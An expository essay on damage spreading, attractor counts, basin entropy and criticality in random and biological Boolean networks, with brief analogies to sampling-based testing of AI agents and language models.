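Derrida and Pomeau compared their predictions with earlier simulations of 108 units. The simulations measured how much a network's state differed between steps 24 and 25. This tests the predictions because a run and the same run one step later are two copies of one network. For K = 3, the measured difference was 0.37 and the prediction was 0.382. For K = 5, they were 0.485 and 0.481. For K = 2, the critical case, the measured difference was 0.113 and the prediction was 0. Derrida and Weisbuch found that this leftover difference shrinks with the number of units N only as N^(−0.27), so halving it takes about 13 times as many units.

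Averaging the growth factor over all states can give the wrong answer when the rules are not independent random tables. Suppose every unit outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. The average growth factor is 1, which suggests a critical network, but Drossel shows that the network ends up switching between all 0s and all 1s. When all units are 0, flipping one changes nothing at the next step, because each unit that reads it has another input that is still 0. When all are 1, a flip changes two units on average, and that damage is normally gone one step later. Multiplying the growth factors over the full cycle gives 2 × 0 = 0, so the network is ordered. In general, we have to calculate the growth factor for the states in which the network spends its time. *Canalizing Kauffman networks* makes a similar correction for canalizing rules, which are common in biological models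 and in which one input value alone can fix the output.

**Non-random wiring.** If we know the wiring but not the rules, we can keep the wiring fixed and redraw only the rules. *Interplay between degree and Boolean rules in the stability of Boolean networks* (2020) uses this approach to derive a separate equation for each unit, which works as long as the network has few short loops. Networks wired between neighbors are harder to analyze because damage keeps reaching units that are already damaged.

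### The 2026 renormalization study

In *The damage spreading transition*, Nahum and Roy (2026) calculate how much this matters for units in a row. Each unit's next value depends on its own value and that of one neighbor, which alternates between left and right. If at least one of these two inputs is damaged, the output is damaged with probability p_s. The rules change at random at every step, as in the annealed approximation, but each unit keeps the same two neighbors.

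One damaged unit affects two outputs, so the growth factor is 2p_s. With random wiring, the border is therefore at p_s = 0.5. In the row, it is at about 0.645, where the growth factor is 1.29. At p_s = 0.6, for example, one flip in the row damages 1.2 units on average at the next step, so the formula predicts chaos, but the damage dies out.

Damage in a critical network also fades more slowly when the units are in a row than when they are wired at random. When the time increases tenfold, the fraction of differing units falls by a factor of 10 with random wiring, but by a factor of only about 1.4 in a row. This slow decay is characteristic of directed percolation, a standard model of anything that can spread to its neighbors or die out but cannot start from nothing, such as water seeping down through porous rock. Physicists already knew that damage between two copies behaves this way.

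The new results concern three or more copies. Comparing copies two at a time can miss whether they all agree on a unit, as a small example from Derrida and Weisbuch shows. Take four copies of a four-unit network in the states 1111, 1100, 1010 and 1001. Any two of them agree on exactly two units, and all four agree on the first unit. If we replace 1001 with 0110, any two copies still agree on exactly two units, but no unit is the same in all four.

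Nahum and Roy therefore track which copies agree with which at each place. They use renormalization, a method for finding out which details of a model still matter on larger and larger scales. They find a whole series of decay laws at the border, with directed percolation as only the first. In their simulations of the row, the places where two copies differ become rarer as t^(−0.17), which matches the known value of about 0.16 within the error. Places where three copies are all different from one another become rarer as roughly t^(−0.42), and with four copies the exponent is about −0.69. (A place here means two neighboring units, since a single unit has only two possible values.)

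The border between order and chaos is the same however many copies of the network we compare, so two copies are enough to find out whether damage spreads. Comparing more copies shows how fast a group of different starting states merges into fewer distinct histories, which is closer to what we would want to know about the range of a system's possible outcomes.

Nahum and Roy expect these results to hold only for a limited time in networks whose rules stay fixed, for essentially the same reason that Derrida and Weisbuch's argument eventually stops applying. That time may be long in some systems, because a unit can go many steps without receiving the same combination of inputs twice.

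### Measuring the growth factor by simulation

Software can do the whole calculation for small networks with known rules. *BoolForge* (Kadelka and Coberly, 2025) describes a Python package that generates random networks and calculates the average sensitivity of their rules. Calculating sensitivity is quick for any number of units if each has few inputs, but going through every state of the network is feasible only up to about 25 units.

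When the rules are unknown or too complicated, we can measure the growth factor rather than calculate it. In *Perturbation propagation in random and evolved Boolean networks*, Fretter, Szejka and Drossel (2009) flip h units of a random state and measure the damage one step later. They repeat this for every h from 0 to N and plot the average damage against h. The slope of this "Derrida plot" near h = 0 is the growth factor. Each point in their basic plots averages at least 200 trials, and even networks of 60 units matched the formula very well.

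The closer the growth factor is to 1, the more flips we need to tell the two apart. If we make one flip at a time, the number of differences after one step is roughly Poisson, so its standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a growth factor of 1.5, the standard deviation is about 1.2. With 200 flips the standard error is 0.09, which is small enough to tell 1.5 from 1. For a margin of error of m at 95 percent confidence, we need about 4g/m² flips, where g is the growth factor. When g is near 1, a margin of 0.05 takes about 1,600 flips, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 40,000.

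Flipping several units at once reduces the noise but biases the result. In the K = 3 network, flipping 5 percent of the units gives an apparent growth factor of 1.43 instead of 1.5, because some of the flipped units feed into the same targets. More flips in one network also won't necessarily bring the result closer to the formula's value, because chance differences between rules typically put the growth factor of a single 60-unit K = 3 network about 0.06 above or below 1.5.

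Fretter and colleagues add two checks of whether a one-step measurement holds over more steps. One is to measure the damage after two to five steps and compare it with the result of applying the one-step curve repeatedly. The other is to start from states on an attractor instead of random states. Random networks pass both checks, but the networks the researchers had evolved for robustness fail both.

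Researchers can also measure the long-run difference directly, without calculating the slope. *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (2026) does this for networks of threshold units. It draws 100 networks for each setting and starts 10 runs of each network from slightly different versions of one state, which gives 45 pairs of runs to compare per network. These pairs are less informative than 45 independent ones, because each run appears in nine of them.

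We need to choose the sample size for rare large avalanches separately, because a precise average doesn't show whether they occur. In a large network at the critical point, we need about 36 separate flips for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one avalanche of 100 units or more. For an avalanche of 10,000 units or more, we need about 370 flips, and we have to follow each flip until its damage disappears.

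## Counting the patterns a network can settle into

Kauffman's comparison of attractors with cell types relied on the number of attractors he found in simulations. Critical networks of N units with two inputs each had about √N attractors, or 10 for 100 units and about 170 for 30,000. The true average is far larger. Kauffman had started the networks in many random states and listed where they ended up. This is the obvious method, so it would be easy to make the same mistake with an AI system.

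### How sampling produced a square-root law

Kauffman's 1969 simulations used at most 200 random starts per network. When later researchers used 1,000 starts, the number of attractors seemed to grow in proportion to N, and others then found faster growth. Samuelsson and Troein (2003), in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, reproduced this disagreement in a single experiment. They generated 1,000 random networks of each size, up to about 10,000 units, and varied the number of starts per network from 100 to 100,000. The count closely followed √N with 100 starts, but grew faster than √N when they used more.

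They also checked the simulations against the true average number of two-step cycles, which they could calculate. In small networks the simulations found nearly all of these cycles, but in large networks they missed the vast majority.

The sizes of the basins explain this. A random start lands in a given basin with probability w, the basin's share of all states, so the probability that n random starts all miss that basin is (1 − w)ⁿ.

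| Basin's share of all states | Chance that 100 starts miss it | Chance that 1,000 starts miss it | Chance that 100,000 starts miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

If a larger share of attractors have tiny basins in large networks, a fixed number of starting states will miss a larger fraction of the attractors as N grows. Sampling then underestimates both the number of attractors and how fast that number grows with N.

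### Why the number outgrows every power of N

Samuelsson and Troein proved that the average number of attractors in critical networks with K = 2 grows faster than any power of N. Their proof counts cycles of one length at a time.

Fixed points are the easiest patterns to count. With unbiased random rules, each state leads directly back to itself with probability 2⁻ᴺ. There are 2ᴺ states, so the average number of fixed points is exactly 1, however large the network is.

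On a cycle of L steps, each unit repeats a sequence of L values. If we treat the whole sequence as the unit's "value", a cycle is an assignment of sequences to units in which applying the rules at any step gives each unit the next value in its sequence. We can therefore count cycles in much the same way as fixed points.

In a large critical network of N units, nearly all units are frozen, so their sequences are constant. Most of the others have only one input that changes, and they pass on its sequence one step later, either unchanged or with 0s and 1s swapped. Sequences that differ only by a delay or a swap therefore belong to one family. The average number of L-step cycles grows as N^(F/3), where F is the number of families of non-constant L-step sequences. F is one for L = 2 or 3; three for L = 4 or 5; nine for L = 7; and 93 for L = 11. The average number of 7-step cycles therefore grows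 as N³, and the average number of 11-step cycles as N³¹. For any fixed power of N, the average number of cycles of some length grows faster.

Drossel's *On the number of attractors in random Boolean networks* connects this calculation to the wiring. Only the relevant units, which keep changing and influence their own later values, determine the attractors. A critical K = 2 network has on the order of N^(1/3) relevant units, in separate groups that are mostly simple loops. Because the groups don't affect one another, the number of possible combinations of their attractors is the product of the number of attractors in each group.

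### The exact result for one input per unit

Critical networks with K = 1 consist entirely of such loops and the branches attached to them. Every unit copies or inverts one other unit. If we trace the inputs backwards from any unit, we eventually reach a unit we have already passed, so every unit is on a loop or on a branch that starts from one. Branch units only repeat a loop's earlier states, sometimes inverted. If m units are on loops, they have 2ᵐ joint states, each of which lies on an attractor.

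*Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential* (Fink and Sheldon, 2023) shows a typical network of 100 units, 16 of which are on loops: one loop of a single unit, one of three units and two of six. If each loop has an even number of inverting units, every loop returns to its starting state after 6 steps, so no attractor is longer than that. The 65,536 loop states therefore form at least 10,923 attractors, and the exact number is 11,120. A hundred random starts would find about 100 of them and 200 starts about 200, so the count would mostly reflect the sample size.

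Fink and Sheldon proved that the average number of attractors in these networks grows as (2/√e)ᴺ, or about 1.213ᴺ. Each extra unit on a loop doubles the number of loop states, but networks with many loop units are rare. The probability of m loop units falls roughly as e^(−m²/2N) when m is small compared with N. Networks with about half their units on loops contribute most to the average number of loop states. Dividing the number of loop states by the attractor length gives the number of attractors, which grows at the same rate because the lengths grow much more slowly than the number of states.

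For N = 100, (2/√e)ᴺ is about 240 million, compared with 10 from the square-root law. But this is the leading term of an average, and the typical network above has at most 11,120 attractors. Only about one network in three million has 50 or more of its 100 units on loops, yet such networks account for much of the average. A simulation of 1,000 random networks would almost certainly include none of them. Sampling can therefore miss both small basins within a network and the rare networks that dominate the average.

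Bavisetty, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation theory governs attractors of critical Boolean networks with connectivity one*, found that rare networks also inflate the average attractor length across networks. They treat the loops as a permutation, a rearrangement in which every value moves one place along its loop. The order of a permutation is the number of steps it takes to return every value to its original place, so loops of 4 and 3 units have order 12. They proved that a network's average attractor length is always between about 0.32 and 2 times this order, which let them apply existing theorems about permutations. In a typical network, the longest attractor grows roughly as e^((ln N)²/8). The average over all networks grows roughly as e^(N^(1/3)), which is eventually much faster.

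For K = 2, the exact growth rate is unknown. Fink and Sheldon suggest it is also exponential if all critical networks behave alike, as many researchers believe.

### Attractors that depend on exact timing

Many of these attractors differ only in timing. *Permutation order governs basin entropy in critical one-input Boolean networks* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two units form a loop, where one copies and the other inverts. The pair cycles through the states 00, 01, 11 and 10, so on its own it has one attractor. Five such pairs with no connections between them have 1,024 joint states, and each state repeats after four steps, so there are 256 attractors. Every pair goes through the same cycle in all of them, and the attractors differ only in how many steps each pair is ahead of the others.

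If we update one randomly chosen unit at a time, each pair still goes through its four states in the same order, but at irregular intervals. One pair can move a step ahead of another at any time, so the offsets between pairs change and all 256 attractors merge into one.

Greil and Drossel showed that this happens in critical networks generally. An isolated loop of any length keeps at most two attractors, as the ring of copying units did. In K = 2 networks, some groups are more complicated than loops, but each stretch between units with two relevant inputs can behave in at most four ways. A network has on the order of ln N such stretches, so the number of attractors is at most about 4^(ln N) = N^(ln 4), or roughly N^1.39.

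The measured growth is much slower. *Parity and time-reversal elucidate both decision-making in empirical models and attractor scaling* reports an exponent of 0.12 ± 0.05, with an average of about four attractors in networks of around 4,000 units. The method searches for groups of units whose values keep one another in place, fixes those values, simplifies the rest of the network and repeats. Because it doesn't rely on random starts, undersampling is unlikely to explain the low number. The method gave an exact count for more than 96 percent of over 10,000 networks, and upper limits for nearly all the others also gave slow growth.

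In *Number and length of attractors in a critical Kauffman model*, Drossel, Mihaljev and Greil attribute the vast number of attractors to synchronous updating. Similarly, if several AI agents answer in fixed rounds during a test but at irregular times in use, some of the patterns seen in the test may not occur in use.

### Why "it must eventually repeat" doesn't help

Strongly chaotic networks have few attractors, but they can be extremely long. In the extreme case, every unit has all N units as inputs, and each state's successor is a random choice from all M = 2ᴺ states. Physicists call this a random map.

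We can estimate when a run first repeats a state by the method used in the birthday problem, which is to find how many people must be in a room before two are likely to share a birthday. After t steps without a repeat, the chance that the next state has already been visited is about t/M, so the first repeat comes after about √(πM/2) steps on average. For 100 units, this is about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ steps, or 45 years at a million steps per second. Adding 20 units makes the wait about a thousand times longer. On average, about half of the steps before the first repeat are transient and half lie on the cycle.

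The number of attractors, by contrast, grows only in proportion to N, and a network of 100 units has about 35 on average. Average cycle length also grows exponentially with N in chaotic networks with fewer inputs per unit, although these networks do not match the random map exactly.

Any finite deterministic system must eventually repeat, but this fact is useless for forecasting. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible full windows, so if sampling is deterministic, a repeat is guaranteed only within that many steps. When a model's text starts repeating after a few dozen steps, as sometimes happens, the cause must be something about the model and the loop rather than just the finite number of states.

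### Fixed points that ordinary runs don't find

Marcus and colleagues studied fixed points in networks whose units have C inputs on average. The average number of fixed points is exactly 1 on both sides of the border at C = 2, but the average is again misleading. At C = 1.5, half of large networks have no fixed point. The other half have 1, 2, 4 or some higher power of two, depending on how many short loops can hold either of two patterns. As C approaches 2 from below, the chance that a network has any fixed point falls to zero, and a few networks with very many fixed points keep the average at 1.

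Chaotic networks can also have fixed points, but a run from a random start will almost never reach one. In simulations of 1,500 units at C = 3, no run reached a fixed point in the time tested. The only general way Marcus and colleagues know to count fixed points in this regime is to test a number of combinations that grows exponentially with N.

### Weighting attractors by their basins

A plain count treats an attractor that captures almost every start the same as one that captures almost none. Krawitz and Shmulevich, in *Basin Entropy in Boolean Network Ensembles*, proposed a measure that takes basin sizes into account. If attractor i has a share bᵢ of all states in its basin, the basin entropy is

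H = −Σ bᵢ ln bᵢ

H is the standard measure of uncertainty from information theory, applied to which attractor a random start will reach. It is 0 if there is only one attractor and ln n if there are n attractors with equal basins. The three-unit network has basins of 5, 2 and 1 states out of 8, so H is about 0.90. The effective number of attractors is e^H, here about 2.5.

The effective number can be very different from the plain count. Suppose one basin contains 99.9 percent of the states, and a million others share the remaining 0.1 percent equally. The network has 1,000,001 attractors, but H is about 0.02 and the effective number is 1.02. We could predict a typical run by treating the network as having a single attractor. A safety test would also have to account for the rare attractors, because a system that starts 10,000 times a day would end on one of them about ten times a day.

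Krawitz and Shmulevich calculated the exact basins of random networks with 10 to 20 units, and estimated those of critical networks with up to 500 units from about 2,000 starting states each. Average basin entropy grows with network size only in critical networks. It stays bounded in ordered networks and levels off at about 0.61 in chaotic ones, slightly less than the entropy of two equal basins.

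This low value means that we can often guess which attractor a run of a chaotic network will reach, but it doesn't make the network predictable. The attractor may be a cycle of 10¹⁵ states, and we can't tell from the entropy where on the cycle the run will be.

Liu and colleagues proved in November 2026 that the loops of a critical one-input network determine its basin entropy almost exactly. The entropy is m ln 2 minus the logarithm of the permutation's order, with an error between −0.69 and +0.76 for networks of any size. Krawitz and Shmulevich had added up the entropies of the separate loops, which ignores the offsets between them. Each of the five pairs, for example, has an entropy of 0, but together they have an entropy of ln 256, or about 5.5. The error from adding up the loops is comparatively small in the average over many large networks.

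*Upper bound for the stability of Boolean networks* (2025) derives the highest stability a network can have given its basin sizes. For networks that reach this limit, stability falls roughly linearly as entropy rises. This means that when many basins of similar size divide up the states, more one-unit changes must lead from one basin to another.

We can also estimate basin entropy from recorded runs without knowing the rules. *Entropy of complex relevant components of Boolean networks* (2007) demonstrates this and notes that it also works for networks with random behavior, so we might be able to measure basin entropy on AI systems. But if we insert the observed frequencies directly into the formula, the estimate from n runs cannot exceed ln n. With 100 runs the limit is 4.6, whereas the typical 100-unit network above has an entropy of at least 9.3.

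### Why calculating the attractors is hard

We can try to calculate a network's attractors from its rules instead of sampling them, but complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that any method can do this efficiently for all networks.

Deciding whether a Boolean network has a fixed point is NP-complete. We can check a proposed fixed point quickly, but a fast way to find one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Counting the fixed points is at least as hard. *Scalable Counting of Minimal Trap Spaces and Fixed Points in Boolean Networks* (Kabir, 2025) notes that it is complete for #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

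For longer cycles, the difficulty depends on which rules the units may use. Drobyshev and Bokov (2026), in *A Complete Complexity Dichotomy for Cyclic Attractor Detection in Boolean Networks*, consider the question of whether a network has a cycle of exactly k steps, for any fixed k of 2 or more. They proved in June 2026 that every family of rules makes this question either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete, with nothing in between. (A family here includes every rule that we can build by combining its members.)

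The question is easy if all rules are ANDs, if all are ORs, or if all are exclusive ORs, which output 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. With exclusive ORs, finding a cycle amounts to solving linear equations. The question is NP-complete if the family contains any of three rules: the majority of three inputs, "x or both y and z", or "x and at least one of y and z". Combining ANDs and ORs can produce all three, so even the kinds of rules in our three-unit network make the general problem hard.

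The majority rule shows how the difficulty arises. If two of its inputs differ, the output equals the third input, so a signal can pass through. If they are equal, they fix the output and block the signal. So whether a signal can travel around a loop and form a cycle may depend on whether the rest of the network can keep certain pairs of inputs different. Finding values that satisfy many such conditions at once is a general logic puzzle.

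Predicting whether a network will ever reach a particular state from a known start appears to be harder still. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Boolean units can imitate the memory and circuits of an ordinary computer, so a general shortcut for predicting networks would also be a shortcut for all those computations. Simulating the network always gives an answer eventually, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with N. Both results also hold mathematically for recurrent networks of threshold units, because these units can compute majorities, ANDs, ORs and inversions.

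However, completeness describes the hardest cases, and many real networks are much easier. Current software often looks for trap spaces, which are sets of states where some units have fixed values that can never change once the network enters the set. Trap spaces do not depend on the order of updates, and each of the smallest ones contains at least one attractor. *mpbn* (2024) presents a tool for finding them and tests it on random networks of up to 100,000 units. Kabir's method estimates the number of trap spaces without listing them all.

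An attractor can lie outside all the smallest trap spaces, but this seems to be very rare when nodes update one at a time. *An open problem* (2024) set out to collect 1,000 random networks with such an attractor for each combination of size and number of inputs, and had to test more than 100 million networks in total.

These tools work from explicit logical rules, usually with few inputs each. Nobody has a comparable description of a large language model, so for agents we have to rely on sampling.

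### What a sample of runs can establish

The number of behaviors found from sampled starting states is a lower bound on the total. If 100 runs of an agent end in 12 different patterns, the agent has at least 12.

We can also use the same runs to estimate roughly how much we have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, estimates the chance that the next run will show a new pattern as the share of runs whose pattern occurred only once. If 5 of the 100 runs ended in patterns that no other run reached, that chance is about 5 percent. In the typical 100-unit network with its 11,120 attractors, nearly every run would end on an attractor that no other run reached, so the estimate would be close to 100 percent. Kauffman could have seen from this that his list was far from complete. We cannot tell from the estimate how many patterns are missing, or whether any of them is dangerous.

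It also applies only to new runs whose starts are chosen in the same way as the tested ones. A basin that contains very few random starts may contain many of the starts that users provide, and an attacker can deliberately choose a start inside it. Noise during a run can also move the system to a pattern that no tested start led to.

Finding small basins with random starts takes many runs. For a 95 percent chance of hitting a basin with share w, we need about 3/w starts, or 3,000 for a share of 0.1 percent. If we are worried about a particular pattern, it takes less computation to put the system into that pattern and see whether it stays there. This can show that the pattern lasts, even if none of the random starts reached it.

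## Checking the theory against networks shaped by evolution or training

The formula 2p(1 − p)K assumes random wiring and rules, which a trained model does not have. Gene networks are the best-studied test of how well the formula works for non-random networks, because evolution shaped them and biologists have described many of them with explicit Boolean rules.

Much of this work concerns the criticality hypothesis, the idea that evolution keeps living cells near the border between order and chaos. The usual argument is that an ordered cell would respond too little to its surroundings, while molecular noise would too easily disrupt a chaotic one. If natural selection reliably led to a growth factor of 1, we might expect training to do something similar.

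### Evidence that cells are nearly critical

Balleza, Alvarez-Buylla and colleagues (2008), in *Critical Dynamics in Genetic Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks from five organisms and calculated each network's growth factor from the slope of its Derrida plot.

| Network | Genes | Rules | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* (a gut bacterium) | 1,481 | random | 1.03 |
| Baker's yeast | 3,459 | random | 1.04 |
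| *B. subtilis* (a soil bacterium) | 830 | random | 0.83 |
| Fruit fly, body segments | 60 | known | 0.91 |
| Thale cress, flower development | 15 | known | 1.13 |

All five values are fairly close to 1, but the three large networks are weak evidence because biologists knew which genes regulate which but hardly any of the rules. Balleza and colleagues drew the rules at random and used measurements of gene activity only to estimate the bias. For *E. coli*, they could infer 264 of the roughly 16,000 entries in the rule tables. Its genes have 2.1 inputs on average and the estimated bias is 0.576, so the formula gives 1.04 without any simulation. This shows that *E. coli* would be nearly critical if its rules were random, but it is uncertain whether they are.

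Biologists can run knockout experiments without knowing the network's rules. They delete one gene from a yeast cell and measure which other genes become more or less active. Villani, La Rocca and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Criticality in Gene Regulatory Networks*, treat the affected genes as an avalanche. Their data cover 1,484 yeast strains, each missing a different gene, with measurements of 6,182 genes in each.

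A disturbance in an ordered network with growth factor g affects 1/(1 − g) units on average, including the first. Villani and colleagues use this relation to estimate g from the size of avalanches. If the average avalanche contains s genes, the best estimate is 1 − 1/s. The yeast avalanches contained 8.9 genes on average, which gives a growth factor of 0.89, with a margin of error of 0.02. By this estimate, the yeast network is slightly ordered.

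However, gene activity varies continuously, so researchers have to choose how large a change must be to count. The average of 8.9 genes is based on changes of at least threefold. A twofold threshold gives an average avalanche of 24 genes and a growth factor of 0.96, while a fourfold threshold gives 5.4 genes and 0.81. The criteria used by the biologists who collected the data would give a growth factor of 0.98. Villani and colleagues prefer a threefold threshold partly because much lower ones produce more avalanches of two genes than of one, which looks like measurement noise. They also point out that the theoretical distribution of avalanche sizes fits best at thresholds of 3 to 3.5, but this argument assumes the model that the data are supposed to test.

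The margin of 0.02 does not include the uncertainty about the threshold. The formula also gives a result below 1 for every finite average. The better evidence against chaos is that the largest avalanche at the threefold threshold reached only 440 genes, about 7 percent of those measured. I conclude that yeast is probably not chaotic, but its distance from the border is uncertain. Anyone who tests a language model must similarly decide how much two texts must differ to count as different.

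*A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* (Kadelka, Butrie and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey. It covers 122 gene-network models from the biomedical literature, with 5,112 regulated genes in total. Experts wrote each model's rules by hand, and the survey excludes near-duplicates. The average growth factor was 1.0014, with a standard deviation of only 0.09 between models.

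Wiring density made almost no difference to the growth factor. The models ranged from 1.2 to 6.5 inputs per gene, and the correlation between the two was 0.03. With unbiased random rules, the growth factor would have risen from 0.6 to more than 3 over the same range. So something in the rules compensates for the extra wiring, at least in the models that experts write.

### The effect of input units

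Many of these models contain units that represent conditions outside the network, such as temperature or the presence of a nutrient. Nothing in the network regulates these input units, so each behaves like a unit that only copies itself. If one is flipped, it stays flipped, and the damage never falls below one unit.

Park, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos*, argue that including input units in the average explains most of the apparent criticality. Suppose a network has 20 units, five of which are inputs. Flipping one of the 15 internal units leaves an average of 0.7 damaged units after one step. Flipping an input leaves two, the input itself and one unit that receives its signal. The average over all 20 is (15 × 0.7 + 5 × 2)/20 = 1.025, so the network looks critical even though disturbances that start inside it tend to die out.

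Park and colleagues examined 72 published models, of which only nine had no input units. When they flipped inputs as well as other units, the growth factors clustered near 1, as in earlier studies. When they held the inputs fixed and flipped only the other units, most fell below 1. In a model of gut bacteria, the growth factor dropped from about 1 to 0.39. A few models remained above 1, including one of the thale cress cell cycle, at more than 1.2. Kadelka accepts in a later review, *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2026), that proper treatment of the inputs moves most models towards order.

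They also followed the damage for thousands of steps instead of one. In large random networks, the growth factor determines whether damage lasts. In the biological models, it was only weakly related to the long-run difference when all units updated together, and unrelated when they updated one at a time in random order. A model of tumor cell migration had a low growth factor but a large long-run difference when its inputs could change. A one-step measurement is therefore not enough to tell whether damage will last in networks of this kind.

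Some long-run differences are only differences in timing. For example, a unit that inverts itself at every step alternates between 0 and 1. If we flip it in one of two identical copies of the network, the unit's values in the two copies differ at every later step, but both still alternate. Park and colleagues therefore also compare each unit's average value over time, which ignores such delays. By this measure, even large and lasting damage often had little effect on the behavior of the modeled cell.

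The study leaves open whether whole cells are critical, because each model describes one part of a cell in isolation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that criticality could still arise from interactions between ordered parts. Their distinction between inputs and internal units is also useful for AI systems. An agent's standing instructions resemble an input unit if the software repeats them in every context. A changed word in those instructions persists, so averaging its effect with that of a changed word in a one-time message would hide what happens to each.

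### How one input can override the others

The extra connections in biological models have little effect because many inputs make no difference most of the time. Kadelka and colleagues give the example of a gene that protein X or protein Y can switch on unless a repressor, Z, is present.

| X | Y | Z | Gene's next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
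| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When Z is 1, the gene is off regardless of X and Y. A rule is canalizing if at least one input has a value that fixes the output in this way. When Z is 0, X = 1 switches the gene on, and when Z and X are both 0, the output depends on Y. A rule is nested canalizing if all its inputs can be put in an order like this, where each has a value that fixes the output if the earlier inputs haven't. The geneticist Conrad Waddington introduced the word canalization in the 1940s for the tendency of embryos to develop normally despite disturbances.

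Canalizing rules are rare among random ones. According to Balleza and colleagues, a random rule with four inputs has about a 5 percent chance of being canalizing, and one with six inputs has a chance of about five in a billion. Yet Kadelka and colleagues found that 94.4 percent of the rules in the expert-built models were nested canalizing.

This largely explains why the growth factors were so close to 1. The average sensitivity of a randomly chosen nested canalizing rule is exactly 1, however many inputs it has, so a network of such rules is critical at any wiring density.

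The pattern may come from the people who modeled the cells rather than from the cells themselves. An expert who starts from a sentence such as "X or Y activates the gene unless Z blocks it" will probably write a nested canalizing rule. Kadelka and colleagues say they cannot rule out such a bias. Kadelka's review adds that some researchers assume nested canalizing rules when they reconstruct a network from limited data, and that models with interesting properties may be easier to publish.

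Balleza and colleagues tested how much canalizing rules would change their result for *E. coli*. About half of the genes with two or more inputs had a canalizing rule by chance. The network stayed close to critical until the share of these genes with canalizing rules passed 70 percent, and then became more ordered. If the true share is close to the share in the expert-built models, *E. coli* may be more ordered than its growth factor of 1.03 suggests.

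### Effective connectivity

Manicka, Marques-Pita and Rocha (2022), in *Effective connectivity determines the critical dynamics of biochemical networks*, replace the number of inputs, K, with the effective connectivity, kₑ, which is the average number of inputs needed to determine the output. In the table above, Z alone determines the output in the four rows where Z is 1, and two inputs are enough in each of the other rows. The gene has three inputs, but its effective connectivity is about 1.5.

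They generated 266,400 random networks with different values of K, p and kₑ, measured whether damage grew in each, and searched for the formula that best separated the chaotic networks from the rest. The border they found is

3.94 kₑ p(1 − p) = 1

This formula scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, while K alone did no better than chance. The comparison somewhat understates K's predictive value, because the researchers deliberately included networks with many different values of kₑ for the same K, which ordinary random rules would rarely produce.

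The number 3.94 comes from fitting the data, so this formula, unlike the original, has no proof. But it has done well on networks that Manicka and colleagues did not use for the fit. Across the expert-built models, Kadelka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between 3.94 kₑ p(1 − p) and the growth factor, compared with 0.31 for the original formula.

K and p alone do not determine whether a network is ordered, critical or chaotic. For example, a network that uses all 16 possible two-input rules equally often is critical. The only two of these rules that are not canalizing are exclusive OR, which outputs 1 if its inputs differ, and its opposite. If we leave these two out, K is still 2 and the rules still output 1 half the time overall. But Villani and colleagues calculate that the growth factor falls from 1 to 6/7, or about 0.86, so the network becomes ordered.

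The difference can be much larger with more inputs. Suppose every unit in two networks has five inputs, A to E. In the first network, a unit becomes 1 if A and B are both on and either C is on or both D and E are. In the second, a unit becomes 1 if exactly one of its inputs is on. Both rules output 1 for 5 of the 32 input combinations. We invert randomly chosen inputs in both networks so that, on average, all 32 combinations occur equally often and the growth factor equals the average sensitivity.

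For the nested rule, flipping A changes the output in 5/16 of cases, B in 5/16, C in 3/16, D in 1/16, and E in 1/16, for a total of 15/16. For the "exactly one" rule, flipping any input changes the output when at most one of the other four is on, which happens in 5/16 of cases. The total over all five inputs is 25/16.

| | Nested rule | "Exactly one" rule |
|---|---|---|
| K | 5 | 5 |
| p | 0.16 | 0.16 |
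| 2p(1 − p)K | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| kₑ | about 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 3.94 kₑ p(1 − p) | about 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Growth factor | 0.94 | 1.56 |
| Regime | ordered | chaotic |

The original formula predicts chaos for both networks, while the corrected one classifies both correctly. Anyone who can write out the rules can calculate the growth factor directly, as we just did, without kₑ. But kₑ is useful for explaining why a densely wired network can still be ordered.

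### Attractors can be less stable than their basins

The growth factor and most other measures of stability are calculated from random states. But a cell spends most of its life on an attractor, and so does any network that has been running for a while. In *Attractors are less stable than their basins*, Bavisetty, Wheeler and Kadelka (2025) asked whether a network is as stable on an attractor as it is on the way to one.

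They define a state's coherence as the share of one-unit flips after which the network still ends on the same attractor. In one of their examples, unit A becomes 1 if any of the three units is on, B becomes 1 if A is on and at least one of B and C is on, and C becomes 1 only if all three are off. Five of the eight states lead to the fixed point 100. Across those five states, an average of two thirds of the flips leave the network in the same basin. At 100 itself, only one flip in three does, because flipping B or C sends the network to its other fixed point, 110.

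The basin of 111 in our first three-unit network also has five states. The average over that basin is again two thirds, but the network returns to 111 after any of the three possible flips from 111 itself. Flips from random states in the two basins would therefore not distinguish this attractor from the fragile one.

In the biological models, attractors tended to be more fragile than their basins as a whole. Bavisetty and colleagues analyzed 95 models with up to 64 units, giving all basin sizes equal weight. The network stayed in the same basin after 85.3 percent of flips from anywhere in the basin, compared with 82.5 percent of flips from the attractor. (Attractors with tiny basins showed the opposite pattern on average.) The gap was larger in random networks of 12 units with three-input nested canalizing rules, at about 75 against 69 percent, and it disappeared without canalizing rules.

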